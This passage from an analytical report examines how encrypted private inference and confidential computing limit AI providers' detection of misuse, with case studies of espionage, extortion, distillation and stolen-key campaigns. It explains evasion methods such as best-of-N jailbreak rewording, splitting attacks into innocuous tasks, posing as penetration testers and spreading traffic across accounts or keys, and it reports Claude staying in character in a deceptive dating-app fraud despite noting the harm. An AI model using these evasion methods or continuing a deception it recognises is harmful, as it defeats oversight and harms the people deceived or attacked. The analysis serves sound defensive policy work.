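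Anthropic can also keep data beyond the 30-day limit if its systems have flagged it or the law requires it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the maximum for flagged content at two years. It criticizes both companies for not publishing their criteria for deciding what is unsafe, since without those criteria a customer can't predict which of its prompts an employee might read.

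Some customers approved. Anthropic's launch page included praise from the security chiefs of the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe, although Anthropic presumably chose which opinions to include. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed the questions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted internal use and that banks, health providers and law firms could not adopt the models.

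Anthropic predicted in its August risk report, which Axios quotes, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. A temporary exception for Fable followed within three months. CX Today's headline overstates that exception, since the rule still stands.

### What a record of the series adds

Best-of-N jailbreaking works because safeguards are not perfectly consistent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

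1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose one rewording in 200 gets through, so p is 0.005. After 300 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. A safeguard that stops 99.5% of attempts will probably fail against anyone who can script a few hundred of them. Cutting p to 0.0005 reduces the attacker's chance to 14%, but 3,000 tries bring it back to 78%. Real rewordings aren't independent, because a filter that stops one will often stop similar ones, so these figures are probably too high for some requests.

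Harmless users also have requests blocked, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence of an attack. But a user who has 298 of 300 requests blocked is very unlikely to be harmless. If the provider suspends the account after 20 blocked attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls to just under 10%.

That is a good argument for keeping some record, but a weaker one for keeping 30 days of prompts. A count of blocked requests per account would expose the attack without storing any customer text. The wording of the prompts matters when the attacker spreads the 300 attempts over 100 accounts. Each account then has only about three blocked requests, which is unremarkable, and the clearest link between the accounts may be that all the requests are for the same thing.

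The content of prompts also matters when no single request is bad enough to block. Axios reported that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A security engineer might ask any of these questions. The count of blocked requests would stay at zero, so the provider would need the content of both conversations, or at least a summary, to notice the sequence.

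The best evidence that this happens is in Anthropic's August risk report. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or API key (the secret code that lets a program use the model) against the customer who owned it, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Anthropic gives no total, so these could be most of the attacks or very few. But the company was defending a rule it expected would lose it customers, which makes it more likely that the benefit was real.

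How long to store records is harder to settle. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. Thirty days of records would cover that whole period, while one week of records would not, but a patient spy could operate for more than 30 days.

Providers can miss misuse even when they can read prompts. In early 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. No privacy promise to a customer prevented Anthropic from reading this traffic, but it learned of the problem from an outside tip, The Next Web reports. Reading everything is also expensive, so providers take samples. One of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its own internal traffic, mainly to catch misbehaving models, covers only 0.2%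 of some categories, according to ai.rud.is. Encryption therefore reduces detection less than it would if providers now read and understood every conversation.

### How far metadata can stand in for content

Metadata works best against stolen credentials, because the provider only has to decide whether a request comes from the usual customer, not whether it is harmful. If an account that has always connected from Ohio during office hours suddenly sends ten times as many requests from another continent at night, the provider has reason to call the customer. Graeber's *Artificial authentication* describes how intruders with stolen Azure OpenAI keys can misuse the models a victim has already set up, and what defenders can look for in the logs.

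Volume can also suggest distillation, in which somebody trains a rival model on another model's answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that uses roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in the copying model. A provider can count requests without reading them, but plenty of honest businesses send 10,000 requests. A high count therefore only flags customers to investigate, and under private inference the provider can't read their requests to find out more.

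*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that traffic patterns can sometimes reveal the topic of a conversation with a language model to someone who can watch the network connection but can't decrypt it. The model usually streams its answer a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words but leaves the size of each piece nearly unchanged, so an observer sees a sequence of sizes and delays that depends on the text.

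McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and timings, holding back a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing.

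McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by combining precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 100%. They write that classifiers scored above 98% on 17 of the 28 models, but their individual results show only 13 models at 98% or higher and 17 above 97%. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, with scores between 71% and 84%. Sizes usually revealed more than timings did.

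These scores come from a test in which nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering. Real traffic would contain very few, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected results for one such conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 5–20% of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms. For one of Google's models, an observer who found 5% of them would also flag so many others that only 0.4% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering.

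The "no false alarms" result is weaker than it sounds. Even if the classifier had been tested on all 11,716 unrelated questions and flagged none, its true false alarm rate could still be around 1 in 4,000. With 10,000 innocent conversations for every target, that would mean two or three false alarms per target. The classifier finds at most a fifth of the targets at that setting, so more than nine in ten flags could be wrong. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading and note that varied real traffic could make the attack less accurate. They also found that accuracy kept improving as they collected more data from one model, so a determined observer might do better than they did.

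A model provider would have some advantages over an eavesdropper. It can query its own model as often as it likes to gather examples, and it knows which account sent each request. But it would need a trained classifier for every topic it wanted to detect, and knowing the topic would not reveal the user's intention, since a bank's compliance officer and a money launderer can ask the same question about the law.

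Providers are also closing the leak. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral does something similar. On the model that McDonald and Bar Or tested with this padding, the score fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) still describes the remaining risk as no longer practical. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, though not for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Injecting fake packets also helped, but it required two to three times as much traffic.

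A company that sells private inference has good reason to adopt such defenses, because a government could use the same patterns that help the company find criminals to find dissidents. Relying on guesses about what prompts contained would also fit poorly with the company's promise that nobody can read them.

### When no model provider is watching

All of this assumes a model provider that wants to catch misuse. When somebody runs an open-weight model on rented confidential chips, no such provider is involved, and the company that made the model won't learn of it. The monitoring stages exist only if the user builds them. The model may still refuse some requests, but anyone who controls the weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

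Users don't have to rent the chips. Phala's *Private Inference* offers open-weight models that run inside TEEs, with no logs and no readable text on the host. Phala labels two of them "Uncensored", which usually means that someone has altered a model to remove its refusals. The two are versions of the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The GLM version costs $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, and developers can switch to it by changing one address in software they wrote for OpenAI's service.

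Phala is the model provider here, and it has given up the ability to read its users' prompts. It still has their account keys and could close an account after a complaint, but nothing in the advertised design would prompt it to start an investigation. Some users have legitimate reasons to want a model without refusals, including security researchers and crime novelists, who both run into filters that wrongly block their requests. Neither the model nor the company can distinguish these users from users who intend harm.

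The service seems small so far. As of November 11, 2026, Phala's page lists 648,000 tokens a day through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many model services. One programmer with a busy AI agent can use that much. The figure excludes customers who connect to Phala directly.

How much this matters depends on what the models can do. Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to approved partners because of its hacking ability. According to the blog ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3 is equally capable, and anyone can download it, but the blog gives no test results to support the comparison. If the claim is roughly right, strict monitoring of the best closed models mainly stops attackers who haven't thought of using a downloadable one.

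Encryption accounts for only part of that problem, since no provider monitors an open-weight model running on a user's own hardware either. On rented chips, confidential hosting prevents the provider from falling back on inspecting the machine's memory after a victim complains or a court issues an order. On an ordinary virtual machine, that memory could reveal the prompts and the stolen files.

Many attackers kept using Anthropic's models even when open-weight alternatives were easy to find. The company's September report covers suspected state-backed groups, criminals and spyware vendors who used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos apart from one case of distillation. The safeguards and the retention rule may have deterred attackers, or the more skilled ones may have escaped detection. Attackers who had already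 moved to an encrypted open-weight model would not appear in Anthropic's records.

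## Can a provider still detect dangerous training?

People who rent chips can train a model from scratch or retrain an open-weight model for a new purpose, and the compute provider may be the only outsider able to notice. To detect dangerous training, the provider would have to determine whether a job is AI work, whether it is training a model or only running one, and whether the resulting model is dangerous. Outside measurements can usually show whether a large job is AI work, and often whether it is training. They provide almost no evidence about whether the resulting model is dangerous, so governments and researchers have used the size of the training run as a proxy.

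### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means using outside measurements to infer what kind of job is running. The customer's order is the easiest place to start, because nearly all large AI jobs run on GPUs or similar chips. Some graphics jobs and scientific simulations also use these chips, but Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably tell them apart from AI by how they use the hardware.

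Training a large model also leaves a different pattern from serving one. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and must exchange corrections to its weights after every step, so the traffic between machines is heavy and regular. The chips stay about equally busy day and night for weeks, while little data enters or leaves the cluster. A model that serves customers is busiest when its customers are awake, and it constantly exchanges small messages with outside addresses. Each copy of the model needs only a small group of chips, and the groups rarely need to communicate with each other.

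The network is therefore a good clue. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls fast communication between chips a key requirement for training the most advanced systems. A customer that orders tens of thousands of chips with the fastest available links between them probably intends to train a large model, since serving a model rarely justifies the expense.

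Providers could collect most of these measurements with equipment they already have. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and found that providers often already gather such measurements to tune their services.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can look from outside like serving a model because much of the work is generating text. The model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but they accept that international agreements may later have to cover the other stages.

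### Which signals encryption removes

The table shows how each signal bears on these questions, and what a compute provider keeps when the customer's machines run in confidential mode.

| Signal | What it helps to establish | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours rented | The largest training run the customer could have done | Everything |
| Network layout | Whether the chips could train one large model together | Everything |
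| Traffic between machines | Whether they are in fact working together | Volume and timing |
| Traffic with the internet | Whether the job serves outside users | Volume, timing and addresses |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and how steadily | The overall level, and perhaps the finer pattern |
| Chip and memory utilization | Training or serving, and how much compute | Probably nothing, unless the customer shares it |
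| Performance counters | How many operations the chips performed | Nothing |
| Code, data and memory contents | The kind of job, and the best evidence of danger | Nothing |

The remaining signals come from equipment outside the chips, such as the provider's electricity meter and network switches, which the customer can't turn off. If the provider rents its building, the landlord also has a meter, but no invoices showing which customer was using the power.

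Code and data are the most informative signals, but Heim and colleagues found that providers typically can't inspect or keep them even without encryption, because providers designed their services to prevent it. In routine monitoring, a provider therefore mainly loses detailed hardware measurements when workloads are encrypted.

Network traffic is useful only for jobs that need more than eight GPUs, the number in one protected virtual machine. A customer running a larger job has to connect several of these machines over the provider's network, where the provider can measure the traffic between them.

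### How well does classification work?

The best-known accuracy figure comes from the MIT Supercloud dataset, which holds hardware measurements for more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. According to Heim and colleagues, researchers who trained classifiers on this data in 2022 reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures. Distinguishing architectures is a different task from determining whether a job is training or serving a model. The classifiers also used measurements taken inside the machine, most of which a provider would lose in confidential mode.

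Experiments with power draw are more relevant to encrypted workloads. Heim and colleagues cite research from 2020 and 2021 in which classifiers using only power readings reached similar accuracy on scientific and other high-performance computing jobs. A meter outside the machine can collect these readings whether or not the memory is encrypted. But researchers would have to repeat the experiments on GPUs in confidential mode to find out whether power draw still rises and falls in the ways a classifier needs.

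Heim and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse results in a commercial data center. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than real customers' would be. They also tested only a few hardware configurations and sizes.

Even 95% accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs running, five of which are undeclared training runs, and its classifier is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. It will probably flag all five, along with about 50 innocent jobs, so roughly ten in eleven flags will be false. The provider then has to investigate the flagged jobs. On an ordinary machine, it can ask the customer for an explanation and, with permission, check it against what is running. If the workload is encrypted, the provider can still ask, but it can check the answer only against the outside measurements.

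Heim and colleagues propose a procedure that would still partly work under full encryption. The provider lists the few hardware configurations it sells that could train a very large model, then runs sample jobs on each and measures them. Customers who rent one of these configurations declare what they will use it for, and the provider compares the declaration with the measurements. The provider could also run and measure its sample jobs in confidential mode. If a customer says it is serving a chatbot, but its 10,000 chips run at constant load for three weeks and exchange almost no data with the internet, the provider has good reason to question the customer's claim.

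Heim and colleagues rate classification as "likely feasible" for large-scale pretraining and serving, but Scher and Thiergart consider classification from outside measurements such as power "likely difficult". The ratings differ mostly because Heim and colleagues have commercial customers in mind, most of whom have no reason to hide anything, while Scher and Thiergart assume a government with ample resources that is trying to break a treaty. Both reports expect detection to be harder if customers disguise their jobs or split them up.

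Scher and Thiergart think classification could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they would then have correctly labeled examples of the jobs they need to recognize. Full encryption prevents this access unless the customer agrees to it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists workload classification as an unsolved problem, and it still seems to be one.

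### What a bill reveals about a large run

A provider can learn a good deal about training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, without classifying anything. It needs only the number of chips, their speed, and the share of that speed a real job achieves:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share achieved)

An NVIDIA H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a well-run training job might reasonably use 40% of that capacity. Ten thousand H100s would then perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second, reaching 10^24 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about 289 days.

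The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which the same 10,000 chips would reach in 29 days.

A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, a purchase no provider would overlook. Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. Their estimate looks too high, since by the formula above such a cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. By either estimate, only a handful of customers at any one provider could carry out such a run.

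Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. In its simplest form, it uses the chips' top speed to set an upper limit on how much computation they could have done. If each chip performs at most 10^15 operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes at least 28 million chip-hours, even if no chip is ever idle. A provider can be confident, without reading any of the customer's data, that a customer who rented one million chip-hours did not complete such a run on the provider's machines.

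Encryption makes the upper limit less precise. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more exact 16-bit ones, and a provider that can't see the code doesn't know which format the customer used. To be safe, it has to assume the faster one, which halves the minimum to about 14 million chip-hours. Without utilization figures, it also has only power and traffic to roughly tell whether a cluster trained one large model, trained fifty small ones, or stood half idle.

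Encryption does little to hide the largest training runs, because the provider still knows when a customer is using 10,000 chips, even if those chips are in confidential mode.

### Retraining a model in an afternoon

A common rule of thumb for language models estimates training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two are for making a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. Retraining a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, which eight chips can do in under four hours.

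| Training compute | Example | On 10,000 chips | On eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Threshold in the US order of 2023 | 289 days | 990 years |
| 10^25 | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 29 days | 99 years |
| 10^24 | A tenth of the EU threshold | 3 days | 10 years |
| 4 × 10^19 | Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 10 seconds | 3.6 hours |

The retraining run is more than two million times smaller than a run at the US threshold. It takes 29 chip-hours, which cost about $60 at the same assumed price. The drug company in the earlier example rented 64 chips for six months, enough for more than 9,000 such runs.

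The resulting model can be far more capable than such a small job suggests, because the retraining adds to whatever the open-weight model could already do. Someone else has already done the expensive part of the training, often on another company's chips and in another country. The provider sees only the last 4 × 10^19 operations, so it can estimate the job's training compute accurately but can infer almost nothing about the model from that estimate.

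A provider can learn very little from an encrypted job of this size. It may notice a download of about 140 gigabytes at the start, which is the size of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter. That suggests AI work, but a huge number of legitimate customers download open-weight models. The job fits inside one protected virtual machine, so the provider has no traffic between machines to measure. Power draw might show that the chips were training, if the results of experiments on power readings also hold in confidential mode. The bill wouldn't show whether the customer was training a model or just running it, because running the same model over 300 million tokens of text takes just as many operations.

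Even if the provider knew that the job was training, it would not know what the model was learning. The formula depends only on the number of parameters and tokens, so 100 million tokens of hospital notes need the same compute as 100 million tokens of malware. Many businesses retrain models to handle their own documents, and a provider that treated every such job as suspicious would investigate a large share of its customers.

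Lower thresholds for certain kinds of data don't solve this. The US order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The drug company's 64 chips would reach that in about 45 days. But whether the threshold applied would depend on the training data, which the provider of an encrypted machine can't see.

Restricting the network doesn't help with small jobs either. Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to divide the operator's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and outside connections that are fast enough for a chatbot's answers but too slow for the corrections exchanged in training. This needs no access to code, so it would also work on encrypted machines. One group would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 operations, but it could finish the retraining job in 14 minutes.

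Providers miss harmful retraining mainly because the job is too small to attract attention, even without encryption. If the police tell a provider about the job, it can look for evidence on an unencrypted machine as long as the customer's files are still there, but on an encrypted machine it can confirm only that someone used eight chips for an afternoon.

A model provider that offers retraining as a service is much better placed to detect dangerous training, because the customer has to hand over the training examples and the retrained model stays on the provider's servers. The provider can screen the examples and test the model before letting anyone use it. It would lose these checks if it moved the service into a TEE without putting the screening software inside too.

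### When frontier models need less compute

The size of a training run is a useful warning sign only if the most dangerous models take the most compute, and recent figures from Anthropic weaken that assumption. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) in response to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies agree not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

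A compute provider could still easily notice these runs, because a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for nearly five months. But a rule that applies only above 10^26 operations would not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and an unknown developer that matched Anthropic's methods could build a comparable model while staying below that threshold.

Regulators could lower the threshold, but would then catch more customers who pose no particular risk. Epoch AI estimates that the world had computing power equal to about 16 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than 4 million of those. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover customers who use 1,000 chips for most of a year. The world has enough chips for 16,000 clusters of that size, most of which would be doing ordinary commercial work.

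The threshold would also have to keep falling, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. The statement about the Claude models covers only "most" of them, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26 operations. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since make training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer using the new methods could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations.

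backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on counting compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let companies publish improvements in training methods on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the necessary cluster shrinks. Nesov is less alarmed, arguing that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Nobody in the discussion has a firm figure for that, and 10^26 operations is still far more than most organizations can afford.

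Later stages of training further weaken the link between size and ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before those stages begin. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Comparisons between companies are rough because they measure loss on different text, but the three Sonnet models show the same pattern within one company.

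Kaplan proposes judging models by what they can do once finished, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much AI development they do themselves. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. These measures would be better indicators of danger than a count of operations, but they all require access to the model or its developer. A compute provider whose customer trains on encrypted chips has neither, unless the customer volunteers for testing.

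## How were known cases of misuse found?

Most claims about how encryption affects misuse detection are predictions, but eight cases from 2025 and 2026 allow a partial check. One involves Microsoft, a compute provider, which learned of the misuse from journalists. The other seven involve Anthropic, which could read most of the traffic but still relied heavily on account records and outside tips.

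### Phone calls on Azure

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. Three of the Israeli sources said the unit used the material to plan airstrikes in Gaza. According to the documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

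A few months earlier, in May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had reviewed its work for Israel's defense ministry by interviewing dozens of employees, assessing documents and hiring an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It warned that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in clouds rented from other companies. Neither limit explains why the review missed the recordings, which were on Microsoft's own cloud.

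Nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. According to Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company never opened the ministry's content and worked from its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. Those records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

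"Could not" here means that Microsoft had promised not to. Smith describes leaving customers' content alone in such investigations as a principle and doesn't mention a technical barrier. There is some reason to think Microsoft could have accessed the data. +972 Magazine reports that Israeli officials worried in 2022 that foreign lawsuits might force cloud companies to hand over stored data. They would have had less reason to worry if the companies held only ciphertext.

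Either way, Microsoft investigated as if the data were encrypted, which makes the case a useful test. Business records gave it enough grounds to cut off a government customer 50 days after the story appeared, but they hadn't led it to the problem earlier, even though engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 were already working on the project by early 2022. The May review also used documents and interviews, but it didn't have the Guardian's precise allegations. The two investigations aren't fully comparable, because the May review was mainly about whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza. Its witnesses may also have withheld information. The Guardian reported concerns that Microsoft's staff in Israel had concealed details of their work on military projects.

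Some of those employees may have been better placed to detect the misuse than any billing system. A bill for 11,500 terabytes doesn't show whether the data is audio or satellite pictures. But one intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit had asked Microsoft's Israeli executives for space to store audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft denies having known about any surveillance of civilians and says its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military said that Microsoft hadn't worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found in its own records.

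Cutting off the service probably didn't end the surveillance. According to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon didn't comment.

Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures* that Microsoft closed the inquiry on June 4, 2026, and promised tighter controls on its work with national security agencies. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that neither Covington nor its technical advisers opened the data. The company is strengthening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts and reviewing how it manages staff who hold foreign security clearances. It will also revisit its policies as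 circumstances change and give employees more guidance and an anonymous way to report concerns. Microsoft could do all of this even if every customer's workload were encrypted. The reporting channel seems the most promising of these measures because it might bring the next tip to Microsoft before it reaches a newspaper.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* objects that nobody examined what the data contained, and that Microsoft's summary leaves out staff departures at its Israeli branch. The digital rights group EFF complained in May that Microsoft hadn't explained exactly which services it had suspended. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the suspension covered the misuse, and Microsoft may not be sure either because it never examined the data.

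### Two attacks through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organizations' networks. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, while MITRE, which keeps a public catalog of attacks, calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor.

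The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Their software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic eventually detected the attackers because their activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

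Some of the evidence was metadata. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic treats as a sign that it was analyzing stolen files. A provider of private inference would still see both patterns. But a programmer whose agent reads a large body of code to fix one bug produces much the same traffic, so metadata alone would have shown that the operation was automated but not what it was for.

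Anthropic could warn the affected organizations because it could read whom the attackers were targeting, which metadata wouldn't have shown. It also needed the text to work out which break-ins were real, since Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic does not say what alerted it to an extortion campaign that it announced in August 2025, or how long the campaign had been running by then. A criminal used Claude Code to steal personal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. All the attacks took place within one month, according to OODA Loop, which cites an interview with Anthropic in The Verge. Anthropic says it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation.

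Afterwards, Anthropic built a classifier for this kind of attack, which suggests that its existing classifiers hadn't caught the attack quickly. The new classifier could run inside a TEE. But Anthropic presumably designed it using what it learned from reading the attacker's sessions, and a provider that can't read attacks will find it harder to keep its classifiers up to date.

### A blocked grant application

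In May 2026, one of Anthropic's biological safety classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that make the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, spread more easily and evade the immune system. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange.

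The investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It routed its traffic through machines in the United States and used a zero data retention service to hide the content. But its developers also used Claude outside that service, through gray-market resellers and fake accounts. Anthropic could read this traffic and probably learned much of what it knows about the platform from it. The developers were building a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model whenever Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the fallback's later code because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

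A classifier inside a TEE could have blocked the same request and sent a warning. It would have been less likely to detect that a civilian application named a military institute, unless someone had trained it to look for that. If the developers had also used private inference for their programming, Anthropic might have had only a blocked request and an account in someone else's name.

Reading the text did not stop the misuse either. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

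In two other biological cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins. The classifiers were designed to allow most of this work because it can also produce painkillers. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions. A provider of private inference could have banned them for the same reason without learning about the toxins, if it could identify the users' location despite whatever they did to disguise it.

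### Thousands of false accounts

Encryption would have interfered least with Anthropic's investigation of mass copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. They allegedly collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation, and TechInformed noted that none of the three had responded publicly by the time it published.

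Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 per account, which wouldn't stand out, but the connections between accounts did. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its public product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. In some cases, other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors.

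A provider of private inference would still have the payment records, the timing, and at least some of the request metadata, a term Anthropic doesn't define. It would lose the prompts, which repeated variations of the same instructions tens of thousands of times. Without the prompts, it could still conclude that one organization controlled thousands of false accounts, which is reason enough to close them, but it would have to guess what the organization wanted. If requests also went through an anonymizing relay and had no accounts attached, the provider probably couldn't connect them to each other either.

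Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool.

Connections between accounts also mattered in detecting a fraud that was hard to recognize even in readable text. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 Claude-powered personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges to users. In a few sampled conversations, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

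A classifier that reads one exchange at a time would probably miss this fraud, whether or not it runs inside a TEE. Anthropic doesn't say what first exposed the studio. Most of the studio's accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic often shuts down such accounts through its general checks for account abuse, which depend much less on what people write.

### A month on stolen keys

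Metadata usually works best against stolen credentials, but in spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist found a way to make it less effective. They wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for exposed API keys, and a program that spread requests across the working keys so that the hacktivist's traffic blended in with the owners'. According to Anthropic, the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

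The hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supplied their software. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had breached at least 14. The attacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions.

Anthropic doesn't disclose how it noticed the misuse. Each key's owner might have seen only a modest rise in the bill. A provider that can't read the text could look for many unrelated customers' keys being used from one network address, but a careful attacker can use many addresses. Metadata therefore seems less useful against stolen keys than against a thief who uses one account carelessly. A classifier inside a TEE might do better, since a request to develop a break-in tool is suspicious whoever owns the key, and more so if the owner runs an online shop.

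### Tips

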